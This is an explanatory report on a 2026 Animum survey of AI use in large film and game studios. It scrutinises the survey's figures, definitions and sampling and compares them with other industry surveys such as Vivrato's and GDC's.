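# The 2026 Animum survey on AI use in large film and game studios

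## What counts as using AI in film and game production?

The 2026 Animum survey found that 17 percent of large film and game studios use AI directly in production, while 63 percent of the professionals surveyed use it in their own work. Sostav's *Только 17% крупных кино- и игровых студий используют ИИ в производстве* (2026), an August article in the Russian trade press, reports both figures. Animum Creativity Advanced School, a Spanish online school of digital art, ran the survey. The participants worked for companies such as ILM, DNEG, Sony, Netflix, Framestore, EA and Ubisoft.

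Some large studios own films, some make effects for films owned by others, and some publish games. The term "AI" also covers a wide range of tools, from a filter that removes grain from a picture to a model that draws the picture. A film or game goes through many production steps before release, and a company may use AI at only one of them. An artist and a manager at the same company can therefore give opposite but accurate answers about AI.

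### An effects shot

Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists make or alter after filming and combine with live-action footage. For example, artists might add a computer-generated creature crossing a street behind an actor.

Work on the creature starts before anyone films the street. The VFX supervisor is in charge. According to *VFX supervisor*, a job profile from ScreenSkills, Britain's skills body for the screen industries, the supervisor and the director or producer decide together which effects each shot needs, and the supervisor's artists then prepare concept art and other prototypes. James Clyne, a senior art director at the effects company ILM, told the trade magazine VFX Voice that ILM's art department develops early ideas directly with the director or the production designer, and sometimes with the studio alone. These people approve the creature's look. Another team may make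 a previsualisation, a rough version of the scene used for planning and never shown to an audience.

The supervisor usually also attends the filming to make sure the crew captures enough usable material. That duty appears in Skills England's *VFX supervisor*, an apprenticeship standard that ILM, DNEG and Framestore helped write. The footage of the actor and the empty street is called the *plate*, the layer the artists will add everything else to.

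Then the editor has to choose which frames the film will use. *The steps a shot goes through*, a lesson from an online course on effects companies, explains that artists can build the creature early, because a model does not depend on the camera angle, but cannot finish the shot until they know which frames the editor has chosen. The production then "turns over" the shot, meaning it sends the plate and instructions to a VFX house, a company that makes effects. Sometimes several houses share one shot, and Autodesk's *Managing Client-side productions*, a guide to software for tracking this work, has a separate procedure for that case.

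Inside the VFX house, the shot enters the pipeline, the fixed sequence of tools, file formats and approvals that all the company's shots pass through. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of AI in effects work by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, gives the usual order: the house takes in the plate, builds its assets, runs simulations, lights the scene, composites it, checks the quality and delivers the result.

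- Matchmove artists work out how the real camera moved and build a 3D camera that moves the same way, a step that CG Spectrum's *The Visual Effects Pipeline* describes. Without it the creature's feet would slide over the street.
- Rotoscope artists cut the actor out of the plate frame by frame, which PremiumBeat's *How an Average VFX Pipeline Works* calls the more tedious alternative to filming against a green screen. The creature can now pass behind the actor.
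- Animators make the creature walk, other artists add dust and light, and a compositor combines all the layers into one image.

The files pass through a database between these steps. Hogg (2025), in *Unsung Heroes of the Pipeline*, interviewed the engineers who build such systems. One of them, Elizabeth Shiers of Outpost VFX, described a loop in which an artist pulls a file from the database into a program, does the work and puts the file back for the next artist.

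Somebody has to approve the work on each pass through that loop. Automatic checks can confirm that a file is technically correct, but Elliott Smith of the effects company One of Us told Hogg that a person still has to look at it in *dailies*, the regular review session, and declare it ready for the next artist. The VFX supervisor leads dailies and, under the Skills England standard, is solely responsible for the quality of the result. Dinur's *Post-Production* also recommends an earlier check, in which the effects house shows the filmmakers a style frame, a single image with the intended look, and gets their agreement before it spends money on tracking and rotoscoping.

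After the house's own supervisor has reviewed a shot, the client's VFX team reviews it. The director has the last say on how the shot looks but is too busy to see every version, so the client's team filters them first, according to *The review process*, another lesson from the same online course. The film's owner may also review the work. Netflix asks for possible final shots, important work in progress and reference images of assets, and its *Status Reporting Instructions* include a field for the date of each shot's next studio review. An approved shot then goes through colour grading and a last quality check before it appears in the released film. Effects artists call the image that passes all these steps "final pixels".

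### A game character

A character in a big-budget game begins with drawings too. *AnimAgents* (2025), a paper on planning animated films, describes a division of labour that large game studios broadly share. Concept designers and art directors define the character's appearance in model sheets and an art guide for later teams, while a creative director oversees the work. In a game studio, the art director typically approves the drawing, and the creative or game director decides whether the character belongs in the game.

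The drawing then has to become an object that a console can display many times a second. A modeller builds its shape from a limited number of polygons, a texture artist paints the surface, a rigger adds a skeleton, and an animator makes it run and fall. Each discipline's lead approves the work. This stage is hard for AI. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a synthesis of qualitative research, discusses work by Begemann and Hutson, who put image and 3D generators into a game pipeline and found a persistent gap between good concept art and usable 3D assets.

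Next, programmers and technical artists place the character in the game engine, the software that runs the game. Testers look for faults, and the publisher's producers usually review the whole game at agreed milestones before they clear it for release. The film creature only has to look right in the frames the editor chose, but players can walk around the game character and see it from behind. The studio may also keep altering the game character for years after release.

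Code also plays a different role in film and games. A small program that sorts the files of an effects shot is not part of the finished film, but the code that moves a game character is part of what the customer buys. A game programmer who uses AI to write it has therefore put AI-written code into the product, even if they generated no images.

### Generative and assistive AI

Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, video, sound, 3D material or code from a prompt or other input. Assistive AI changes material that people have made, or speeds up work on it.

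Denoising is the standard example of assistive AI in film. To render a creature, a computer simulates rays of light for every pixel. Using more rays makes the picture less grainy but takes far longer. A denoiser, trained on other images to distinguish grain from detail, estimates the clean picture from a grainy one. In VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026), Rob Hifle of the effects company Lux Aeterna credits better denoising with significantly faster rendering. In the same article, Neishaw Ali of Spin VFX describes a generative use, in which image generators such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly give filmmakers visual concepts within minutes.

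Games have close equivalents. Studios often record an actor's movements and transfer them to a character, and software that smooths the jitter in the raw recording is assistive. A text-to-image generator that produces twenty versions of the character's armour for an art team is generative. *Generative AI in Game Development* covers interviews with professionals at Finnish game studios about such generators.

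Many tools don't fit neatly into either category. When an artist removes a lamp post from filmed footage, inpainting fills the gap with an image of the street that no camera recorded. Yet Narayan and colleagues list inpainting with denoising and rotoscoping as tasks that the effects industry has used AI to automate for decades. A chatbot that writes a program to rename files is generative by definition, even though the task is routine.

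Whether a studio uses AI depends heavily on the definition. If assistive AI counts, few large VFX houses could truthfully say they use none. Neil Roche of Milk VFX points out in the VFX Voice article that Nuke, one of the industry's core programs, already includes some machine-learning functions. Artists can use these even if no one at their company has made a decision about AI.

### Three levels of use

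In the simplest case of personal use, an artist on the creature shot has four hundred files to rename and asks ChatGPT for a script, meaning a short program. The request is natural because pipelines run largely on Python, a common programming language. Nicholas Hampshire of Framestore told Hogg that Python accounts for 99 percent of the company's pipeline code. The artist runs the script once and deletes it. The artist's company has bought nothing, and its pipeline hasn't changed.

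At the next level, a team works with a tool that the company has approved. Someone has read the licence, checked where uploaded pictures go and decided which projects may use it. Mathieu Raynault, who founded Raynault VFX, told VFX Voice that the company's biggest challenge was finding out which tools are "ready, secure and legally safe to integrate". Production use means AI inside the pipeline on work meant for release, so using an approved tool doesn't always count. Concept artists may use it to try out ideas, in which case its pictures stay inside the company. It is in production use when the team paints a background with it that passes dailies and ends up in the film.

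The deepest level is a tool built into the pipeline. It takes the shot from the database, runs with settings the company has fixed, and saves a new version where the next department expects to find it. A denoiser that starts automatically after every render works like this, and artists may barely notice it. Companies are slow to add such tools, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Anthony Winter of Rising Sun Pictures told Hogg that any change in process can affect the departments before and after it. JP Monroy of Whiskytree said most studios prefer to stay on one version of their software until a project ends. According to ScreenSkills, a supervisor can spend up to two years on a single film, so a company may take a long time to add a tool that an artist can try quickly.

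If a researcher phoned the company making the creature, the answer would depend on the question. The company would say yes if asked whether anyone there uses AI, and yes, for concept art, if asked whether it has approved a generative tool. It would say no if asked whether generative AI is part of the pipeline for finished shots. All three answers would be accurate, and a headline could be based on any of them.

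Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025) reports that major studios, VFX houses and animation companies are researching AI tools, but most restrict their use on client projects. For games, VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) covers a research firm's interviews with 101 senior studio leaders. Nearly all the studios used AI, but more than half said that it was not deeply embedded in production. Animum's two percentages can also both be true, because 630 people in a company of 1,000 could consult a chatbot every day while the company's pipeline contained no AI.

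### Which companies are studios

In film, "studio" traditionally means the company that finances and owns the picture, and Netflix uses the word for itself in its delivery instructions. But VFX companies use it too. ILM worked as a contractor for Netflix on the fifth season of *Stranger Things*, making effects for all eight episodes, and in its account of the work it calls its branches in Sydney, Vancouver and Mumbai studios.

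Some groups both own films and do production work. Sony, for example, owns films through Sony Pictures and makes effects through Sony Pictures Imageworks. Larry Gritz, a software architect at Imageworks, told Hogg that the company does all the work on an animated production, whereas four or five major companies split almost all the effects work on a live-action one. Game publishers such as EA and Ubisoft own many of their games and employ the teams that make them, although they also hire outside companies for some of the art.

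Who owns the material affects who may decide to use AI. A VFX house bids for work on footage that belongs to someone else, so its managers can approve a tool but still need the client's consent to use it on the client's shots. The film's owner can set one rule for every house on the production. It has a practical reason to do so, since the houses exchange material. Diana Lee of Imageworks told Hogg that the company removes its own add-ons from a character's rig before sending it out, so that the file opens in ordinary software elsewhere. An AI tool that only one house had would complicate these exchanges. A publisher that makes its own game can change its pipeline without outside approval, though it may need the owner's consent if a character comes from someone else's film.

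## What did the survey find, and how far can its figures be trusted?

Animum surveyed and interviewed 100 professionals from ILM, Ubisoft and other international companies. This account of the results is based on Sostav's summary of 20 August 2026, which links to an article in El Publicista, a Spanish advertising trade magazine.

| Finding | Share | Whom the percentage describes, in Sostav's wording |
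|---|---|---|
| Use AI directly in production | 17% | large film and game studios |
| Already use AI in their work | 63% | specialists |
| Name intellectual property and legislation as the main barrier | 57% | respondents |
| Name lack of control over results as the main barrier | 55% | respondents |
| Name the limits of the technology as the main barrier | 10% | respondents |
| Work in a studio that bans generative AI completely | 15% | specialists |
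| Use ChatGPT | 76% | people surveyed |
| Use Gemini | 61% | people surveyed |
| Use Claude | 35% | people surveyed |
| Expect AI to be part of big-budget film and game production by 2031 | 85% | participants |

The survey reported some findings without percentages. The professionals use AI mostly for supporting work, such as automating technical processes and writing code and scripts, and less for finished images. Those who generate images often use ComfyUI, a program that runs on the user's own computer, which makes it easier to keep a project confidential. AI is spreading fastest in visual effects, while character animation remains one of the hardest areas for it.

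The 85 percent is the share of people who hold a belief about the industry, not the share of studios they expect to use AI by 2031. Someone could answer yes whether they think a handful of expensive films will have AI in their pipelines by then or that all of them will. A chart that rises from 17 to 85 would be misleading because it would join two different quantities.

### Seventeen percent, not seventeen studios

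The 17 in the headline is a percentage, but the web addresses of both articles omit the percent sign. Sostav's address reads, in translation, "only 17 large film and game studios use AI in production". Anyone who sees only the address could easily mistake the figure for a count of studios.

The Russian wording fits both "17 studios" and "17% of studios", because the words after the figure are the same in either case. In Spanish, the verb in El Publicista's web address is the singular *utiliza*, which fits "17 percent of studios" but not "17 studios". The address also has studios as its subject, so the idea that the figure describes studios probably predates Sostav's translation.

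A count of 17 studios would mean something different, because 17 could be nearly the whole group if there were 20 studios or almost none of it if there were 1,000.

### Figures that don't add up

The percentages for the three barriers add up to 122. Sostav describes each as the main barrier, but respondents could apparently name more than one, since the total could not otherwise exceed 100. Legal concerns (57 percent) and lack of control (55 percent) add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of respondents must have named both. The overlap could be as high as 55 percent, if everyone who named lack of control also named legal concerns.

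The meaning of the 10 percent figure for technical limits depends on how many answers people could choose. If they could tick any number of boxes, nine in ten did not regard the technology itself as a main obstacle. If they could tick only two, some may have thought the technology was poor but the legal problems and lack of control were worse. The categories also overlap. An artist whose image generator keeps changing a creature's face has a technical problem, but would probably tick "lack of control". Sostav concludes that risk holds studios back more than technology does, but this depends partly on how Animum divided up the answers.

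The survey puts ChatGPT use at 76 percent but the use of AI at work at only 63 percent. These figures can't both describe work use in the same group, because everyone who uses ChatGPT at work uses AI at work.

The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different bases. Animum may have asked only the AI users which tools they used. If all 63 of them had answered, Gemini's figure could not be 61 percent, because 38 people would round to 60 percent and 39 to 62. But if one of the 63 skipped the question, all three figures fit: 47 of 62 people is 76 percent, 38 is 61 percent and 22 is 35 percent. In that case, about 47 percent of all respondents use ChatGPT, not 76.

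A fit like this proves little, since several other totals, including the full 100, would also produce the three percentages. Everyone may have answered, with some people counting their use of ChatGPT at home. In that case, at least 13 percent of the respondents use ChatGPT but don't use AI in their work. Either way, the 76 percent is not a reliable figure for the share of film and game professionals who use ChatGPT on the job.

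Other pairs of figures are consistent, and one pair points to a large group that the headline omits. If the 17 percent describes respondents whose studios use AI in production, and another 15 percent work in studios that ban generative AI, then at least 68 percent work in studios that do neither. The share could be higher, because a studio might ban image generators and still run an AI denoiser on every render, and its staff would then count in both the 17 and the 15 percent. Most respondents therefore probably work in studios somewhere between a ban and production use, which might be testing tools, might have approved a chatbot for scripts, or might have no policy at all. Sostav gives no breakdown of this group, although it is the largest.

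Bans also explain less than half of the non-use. Of the 100 respondents, 37 don't use AI in their work, and only 15 are under a ban. Even if all 15 obey it, the other 22 abstain without one. Some may face narrower restrictions, and some may have jobs in which AI is of little use. Others may dislike it. Lane (2026), in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*, covers a Game Developers Conference (GDC) report in which more than half of developers said the technology's effect on their industry was negative.

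At least 46 of the 63 respondents who personally use AI work at studios that, as far as they know, have not put it into production. The number is 46 if all 17 respondents at studios with production use also use AI themselves, and higher if some don't. Those 46 people are nearly half of all respondents.

### A hundred people and an unknown number of studios

Animum surveyed individuals, so to calculate a share of studios, it would have needed to know where each respondent worked and have a rule for counting studios whose employees gave different answers. Sostav doesn't mention either.

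Suppose the 100 respondents work for 20 studios, and 17 respondents say their studio uses AI in production. If all 17 work for the same two studios, then 10 percent of the studios use AI in production, even though 17 percent of respondents reported it.

Suppose instead that each studio supplied five respondents, and that two people said yes in seven studios, one did in three studios, and nobody did in the other ten. That again makes 17 people, but they now come from 10 of the 20 studios, or 50 percent. If Animum had counted a studio only when most of its respondents said yes, the result would be zero, since no studio had more than two yeses out of five.

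All of these results come from the same 17 answers. With exactly five respondents from each studio, those 17 people could belong to as few as 4 of the surveyed studios (20 percent) or as many as 17 (85 percent).

Animum may have counted studios. If so, the 17 percent could be, for example, 1 studio in 6, 2 in 12 or 4 in 24. It could not be a share of the seven companies that Sostav names, because one in seven is 14 percent and two in seven is 29 percent. A percentage based on so few studios would be very rough. If Animum had picked 12 studios at random and found production use in 2, the true share among all large studios could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 45 percent.

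Studio size is a further complication, because a random sample of people contains more employees of a large studio than of a small one. Suppose that only one of 20 studios has AI in its pipeline, and that it employs 17 percent of all staff. In a perfect sample of people, 17 percent would work at a studio with AI in its pipeline, although only 5 percent of studios have it.

The figures also depend on respondents knowing what their own studio does, and a character artist may have no idea what happens in the lighting department. If assistive tools counted, nearly all VFX houses should be reported as using AI, so 17 percent is far too low. Many respondents must have had something narrower in mind, such as generative AI or AI that management had formally adopted. The summary uses the term "AI" for production use and "generative AI" for the bans, so the questions may not have used the same definition.

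In film, people at two companies can describe the same work in their answers, which is mostly not a problem in games. If ILM used an AI tool on effects for a Netflix series, an ILM artist would say that their studio uses AI in production. Someone at Netflix could truthfully answer yes, because the AI was used on a Netflix series, or no, because Netflix's own staff didn't use the tool.

Some people may know the answer but prefer not to give it. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) describes an industry that rejects AI in public and adopts it in secret. Its evidence includes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that nearly 30 of the 250 jobs open at the main studios in late June (about 12 percent) involved AI. Vacancies only show studios' plans, and some of those jobs may have nothing to do with making films. Still, a studio that keeps quiet about AI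 in public may not tell every department about it, and employees who know may not want to tell a school. Both would lower the 17 percent figure.

### How precise 100 answers can be

Even if Animum had drawn its 100 people at random from everyone who works at a large film or game studio, chance would have affected the result, because another draw would have produced a different 100 people. Statisticians measure this effect with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people. For a share of 17 percent among 100 people, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points.

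The true share usually lies within about two standard errors of the sample's figure. The Wilson interval, a refinement of this rule, works better for small shares and here gives a range of roughly 11 to 25.5 percent. For the 63 percent who use AI in their work, it gives 53 to 72 percent. These are 95 percent intervals, which means that if someone drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share.

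The intervals help to sort the survey's comparisons into those that mean something and those that don't.

- Law came out ahead of lack of control by 57 to 55 percent, a difference of two people. The intervals, 47 to 66 and 45 to 64, overlap almost completely, so the survey can't show which barrier professionals name more often.
- Technical limits, at 10 percent, have an interval of about 6 to 17. Both of the other barriers are well clear of that.
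- The 15 percent under a ban and the 17 percent with production use are also too close to rank.
- Personal use and production use are far apart, and no ordinary bad luck in the draw would produce a gap of 46 points.

But the formula treats the 100 answers as independent, and colleagues' answers about the same employer are not. Once one person at Framestore says whether the company uses AI in production, a second person's answer adds little. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of respondents per studio and ρ measures how alike colleagues' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With five people per studio and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 100 answers give as much information as about 33 independent ones. The interval around 17 percent then widens to roughly 8 to 33. If colleagues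 always agreed, the 100 answers would count as 20, one for each studio, and the interval would run from about 6 to 38.

This affects the 63 percent figure less, since colleagues who sit side by side may well have different habits. People also know whether they themselves use a chatbot, so the 63 percent is probably the more reliable of the two headline figures.

Separate figures for film and games would be useful because the two industries differ, but splitting the sample would make the estimates even less precise. If, say, 30 of the respondents worked in games and 5 of them reported production use, the confidence interval would run from 7 to 34 percent, even before any correction for shared employers. Separate figures for effects houses or publishers would have the same problem.

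### How the 100 came to take part

None of these intervals covers errors from the way Animum found its respondents, which Sostav doesn't describe. If certain kinds of people were more likely to take part, their views are overrepresented, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. With 1,000 people instead of 100, the interval around 63 percent would shrink to about three points on either side, but the figure could still be far from the true one.

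If people who use AI were twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it, the survey's 63 percent would correspond to a true share of 46 percent. If non-users were twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they are angry about AI, the true share would be 77 percent. Both values lie outside the interval of 53 to 72 percent. Similarly, if people at studios with production use were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share behind the survey's 17 percent would be 9 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be 29 percent.

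The factor of two is only an illustration, and the real imbalance might be smaller or larger. But a factor of two would still leave a gap between people and studios, since 46 percent is well above 29. The gap would disappear only if the sample were much more lopsided, or if the two questions defined AI so differently that their answers shouldn't be compared. The definitions seem to me the more serious worry.

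Animum could have drawn much of its sample from its own teachers and graduates, although no published evidence shows that it did. AD Education's *Animum*, a profile of the school on the education group's website, quotes the school's director, David Plaza, on the pleasure of working with professionals from companies such as Pixar, Walt Disney Animation Studios and Double Negative, now called DNEG. It also places Animum graduates at Sony Pictures Imageworks and Ubisoft. Three of the seven companies named in coverage of the survey therefore have links to the school.

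If it did, the sample would lean towards the jobs that the school teaches: character design, modelling, rigging, animation, lighting and compositing. It would contain a smaller share of programmers, producers and lawyers than the industry does. Since the respondents use AI most for code and technical chores, a sample with more programmers would probably show more personal use. Producers and pipeline engineers would probably know better than animators what a studio has put into production. A sample full of character animators might be especially quick to call character animation hard for AI, either because they understand the difficulty or because it is their own job.

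Graduates would also skew the sample geographically, because the school draws its students from Spain and Latin America. Many of them work abroad, so the survey doesn't necessarily describe Spanish studios, but it might describe one professional network inside the big international studios. Friends in a network share tools and tips, which would make their answers more alike than those of 100 strangers.

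Surveys of other groups produced very different figures, from 40 percent of game developers in the GDC report (covered by Lane) to 94 percent of studios in confidential interviews with senior leaders (covered by VGC).

### What Animum sells

According to AD Education, Animum has more than 15 years' experience, trains 600 students a year and has over 200 teachers. Its courses and master's programmes prepare people for jobs in film, animation, effects and games. It advertises a placement rate of 80 percent and its standing in the Rookies World School Rankings, which in 2022 put it fourth in the world for 3D animation.

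A school like this has a commercial interest in how people see the future of those jobs. Prospective students want to know whether studios will still hire animators when they graduate. A survey that includes famous companies also gets the school into the trade press at little cost.

That attention is valuable because schools compete for students. Diboos, the Spanish federation of animation producers, found in a study of animation and effects training that private institutions provide most of the courses at university and master's level. Some already put AI in their course titles. *Máster en Animación 3D con Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada*, a brochure from Trazos, a Madrid school with over 15,000 former students, advertises a master's in 3D animation "with applied artificial intelligence". Schools elsewhere also publish research. A white paper by the French school network ESMA collects the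 views of industry professionals and discusses AI as a tool that people must supervise and understand. It then presents ESMA's own answer to the need for training.

It is hard to say which result Animum would have wanted, because the findings could help sell both traditional and AI courses. Low production use suggests that studios still need people who can model and rig by hand, which Animum teaches. High personal use, and the expectation that AI will be everywhere by 2031, could help a school sell AI courses. The course list in AD Education's profile includes no AI course, but the profile is undated and Animum may have added some since.

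An interest of this kind could affect which questions Animum asked, whom it approached and which result it led with in a press release, even if nobody invented any numbers. "Only 17 percent of studios" and "63 percent of professionals" come from the same study, but headlines based on them would give opposite impressions. Animum also has a reason to get the facts right, because a school that misjudged what studios want would place fewer graduates, and its teachers from the industry would probably notice the mistake.

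The finding about the law has some support from Luminate, which is in a different business from Animum and sells data on the entertainment industry. Luminate reported in 2025 that most studios limit AI in client projects, and Animation Magazine's *New Report from Luminate Predicts Animation Jobs Most Likely to Be Impacted* gives copyright and legal risk as the reason. That agrees with Animum's respondents about the obstacle, but it can't confirm the 57 percent, and the report predates the survey by about a year.

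## Why do other surveys report much higher use of AI?

In October 2026, two months after Animum's figure of 17 percent reached the trade press, the consultancy Vivrato reported that 94 percent of the game studios in its study use AI in development. Vivrato counted a studio if AI helped at any stage of the work, and its definition of AI included far more than chatbots and image generators. Most other recent surveys gave figures between these two. Differences in definition explain much of the gap between Animum and Vivrato, but some surveys with almost the same question also got very different answers.

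### Vivrato's interviews with studio leaders

Adam Boyes, a former PlayStation executive, founded Vivrato to help publishers and studios with the business of making games, according to Takahashi's *Adam Boyes’ Vivrato games consultancy expands to 10 people*. A firm like this can win clients if studios believe that everyone has AI but few use it well.

For its VAIA study, Vivrato held 101 confidential one-to-one interviews between April and September 2026 with senior leaders and decision makers, mostly at studios headquartered in North America or Europe. Every interview followed the same guide of 44 questions and covered nine stages of production, from the first concept to running a released game and earning money from it. VGC reports that 97 percent of the leaders had used AI in some form, and 94 percent said their studio used it in at least one of the nine stages. That is 98 and 95 of the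 101 people interviewed.

Vivrato also asked the leaders to rate, out of 10, how deeply AI was built into their production pipeline. Here 52 percent gave a score of 3 or lower. The Gaming Era's *Maioria absoluta dos estúdios na Europa e América do Norte* (2026) adds that the median was 3 and that only 7 percent chose 9 or 10, which leaves about 41 percent between 4 and 8. Use also varied from one area of work to another:

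| Area of work | Studios that use AI there |
|---|---|
| Code and engineering | 86% |
| General productivity | 83% |
| Concept and pre-production | 79% |
| Design and prototyping | 68% |
| Art, assets and animation | 60% |
| Quality control | 57% |
| Narrative and world-building | 55% |

The narrative figure comes from *游戏AI整合中位数才3分，离真正工业化还有多远？* (新品实验室, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese finance site. The summary gives even lower figures for player analytics and monetisation, and describes the sample as mostly makers of PC and console games.

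Vivrato counted six kinds of AI: generative AI, traditional machine learning, automation, models adjusted with a studio's own data, models that look up documents before they answer, and agents, which carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. Boyes told VGC that people usually mean generative AI when they publicly debate AI in games, whereas studios also use machine learning to predict which players are about to quit and rules-based automation to test their games. A rules-based test might walk a character into every wall of a level and report where it falls through. A programmer wrote all the rules, and the software learns nothing. Many developers would not call that AI, and plenty of studios had such tests long before ChatGPT.

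The breadth of this definition probably matters less than it seems. Churn prediction falls under analytics and test automation under quality control, and both areas are near the bottom of the list. Code and general productivity are at the top, where the obvious tools are coding assistants and chatbots, which are generative. If Vivrato had left out churn models and automated tests, its 94 percent might have fallen only to the high eighties.

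The low threshold has a greater effect. According to 新品实验室, Boyes said that some studios use a language model to plan tasks and tidy up meeting notes while others put generated content into the finished game, and both count as using AI. In a large studio, somebody will nearly always qualify. If each employee has a probability *p* of using AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* employees uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 65 percent for a studio of 10 people and over 99 percent for a studio of 50. Colleagues copy each other, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower, but nearly all large studios would still give the same answer to a question about any use at all.

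Interviews by researchers at the Wharton business school also fit a pattern of wide but shallow use. *Beyond Copy and Paste* (2026) draws on 20 interviews with product managers, engineers and designers at studios of several sizes in the United States and the EU, all of which had adopted some AI. Most studios had begun by giving individual employees access to it, and fewer had rebuilt a whole workflow. A programmer at a larger studio said that a colleague still copied problem reports by hand from the company's chat program into its task tracker.

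Vivrato found deeper use in Europe than in North America, with average depth scores of 4.2 and 3.5. In Europe, 70 percent of leaders reported AI use in art, assets and animation, compared with 53 percent in North America. These differences are uncertain because the samples appear to be small. If hardly any studios came from elsewhere, the overall figure of 60 percent for art implies roughly 40 European studios and 60 North American ones. The standard error of the difference would then be about 10 points, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance. Both regional averages are above the overall median of 3, which suggests that a minority of studios with high scores pulled them up.

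### What game developers report about their own work

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a large annual trade event, surveys people across the games industry and published two editions of its survey in 2026. Informa, which organises the conference, sells conferences commercially, and the download page for the November edition, GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026), collects each reader's name, email address and employer.

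The January edition, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), has the clearest wording of these surveys. GDC asked more than 2,300 people, "Do you use generative AI tools as part of your job?" and 36 percent said yes. It also asked, "Are generative AI tools used at your company or in your department?" and 52 percent said yes. Neither question covers churn models, test scripts or denoisers, though some respondents may have mistaken them for generative AI.

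The 36 percent figure averages very different groups. At game studios, 30 percent of people used the tools, compared with 58 percent at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. Use was also more common among upper management (47 percent) than the lower ranks (29 percent). This means Vivrato interviewed the people in a studio who are most likely to use AI themselves.

The respondents also differ from Animum's. Fifty-four percent lived in the United States, and 62 percent worked for game companies. Fewer than a third of those game workers were at AAA studios, which make the most expensive games. They made up about 19 percent of the whole sample, or about 440 people, which is still more than four times the size of Animum's entire survey.

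GDC didn't ask whether AI output reached the released game, but its list of tasks gives a rough idea. Among respondents who used generative AI, 19 percent (about 7 percent of all respondents) generated assets with it, and 5 percent (about 2 percent of all respondents) used it for features that players encounter. Code assistance was more common, at 47 percent of users, or about 17 percent of all respondents. That matches Animum's 17 percent only by coincidence, since GDC counted people and Animum counted studios.

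The answers to the two GDC questions also show a small version of Animum's gap between people and studios. GDC reports that 35 percent of non-users said their company used generative AI. If the same people answered both questions, about 82 percent of users must have said so too for the overall figure to reach 52 percent. The other 18 percent used the tools in their own jobs but did not report any use at their company. Some may work alone or freelance, and others may use a chatbot without counting it as company use.

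GDC surveyed more than 2,600 people in 69 countries for the November edition, according to *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026). The share who use generative AI at work had risen to 40 percent. *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (IT之家, 2026) reports that 57 percent of these users use it every day, which would be 23 percent of all respondents. The daily figure is less certain than the 40 percent, because *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) links the 57 percent to a list of tasks instead.

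A four-point rise is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. But it may not mean that any developer changed their habits, because GDC recruited more people outside North America and Europe for the later edition. GDC, which had changed its questions and sample, warned in January against comparisons with earlier years.

By contrast, a survey by the research firm Omdia and the Game Developer Collective found that 29 percent of developers used generative AI tools in early 2026, down from 36 percent a year before, according to Outlook Respawn's *Generative AI Use Among Game Developers Falls to 29% in 2026*. Omdia sells market research and also worked on the January edition of GDC's survey. The 29 percent nearly matches GDC's 30 percent for people at game studios, so the two surveys agree on the level of use in early 2026 once marketers, publishers and investors are excluded. They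 don't establish whether use is rising or falling.

### Surveys by companies with AI to sell

In 2025 the Harris Poll surveyed 615 game developers in five markets for Google Cloud. KitGuru reported a widely repeated result under the headline *Google study shows 87% of game devs use AI now*, but the 87 percent refers to AI agents, which are only one kind of AI. Google's own *AI meets the games industry* calls AI "already ubiquitous in game development". Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since it employs a Google Cloud director, Jack Buser, to sell AI to game studios (Barr, 2026, *Meet the Google Exec Trying to Convince a Skeptical Gaming Industry*).

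Unity, which sells the engine that many games run on, surveyed developers for its 2026 industry report. Only 5 percent chose "I do not use AI", while 62 percent used it for help with code and 44 percent for writing and narrative design. Wccftech's *Unity’s 2026 Game Dev Report Points to Smaller Teams Making Games* notes that the results don't show how much of this work ended up in a finished game. A team might generate placeholder dialogue for a prototype and then have a writer replace every line.

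Organizations that don't sell AI also report high figures. A Japanese industry body found in September 2026 that over 85 percent of the country's game developers use AI (Haddick, 2026, *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*). They use it mainly for debugging, although some use it for assets that appear in games. The industry body represents companies that might welcome cheaper production, but it has no AI product to promote.

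Placing results from different surveys on one timeline can badly mislead readers. *AI in gamedev*, a promotional page from Room 8 Group, which does art and development work for studios, reports that use grew from 36 percent of developers in the first quarter of 2025 to about 90 percent in the fourth. But the 36 percent matches Omdia's result for early 2025, while the 90 percent is much closer to the result of Google's poll. When Omdia repeated its survey a year later, use had fallen to 29 percent.

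### Film and animation workers

Film has less evidence of this kind. The largest recent survey of its animation workforce is part of ANIMA MUNDI, an EU-funded project on the European animation industry. Vlassis and four colleagues at the University of Liège published the results in *D5.5 Stakeholders' needs and impact of new technologies on EAIE value chain* in October 2026. They used an online questionnaire to ask professionals and other people with a stake in the industry what opportunities and risks they saw in generative AI and in global streaming platforms, and received 446 valid answers. Respondents saw more risk than opportunity in both, and were especially worried about AI.

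The questionnaire measured opinions, so its headline findings don't include a rate of use to compare with Animum's 63 percent. The university isn't selling tools or courses. But the project exists to promote European animation abroad and has "intellectual property" in its title, which may have influenced the choice of topics.

A June 2026 survey did measure AI use among creative workers in general. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports that more than half use AI, with higher rates among those who can "afford to take the risk". That result is compatible with Animum's 63 percent, but many creative workers are outside film and games. For film, the closest company-level comparison is still Luminate's finding that most studios limit AI on client projects.

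### The surveys side by side

| Survey and source | Who answered | About whom | What counted as AI | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animum, via Sostav | 100 film and game professionals | Large studios | "AI", with no published definition | Direct use in production | 17% |
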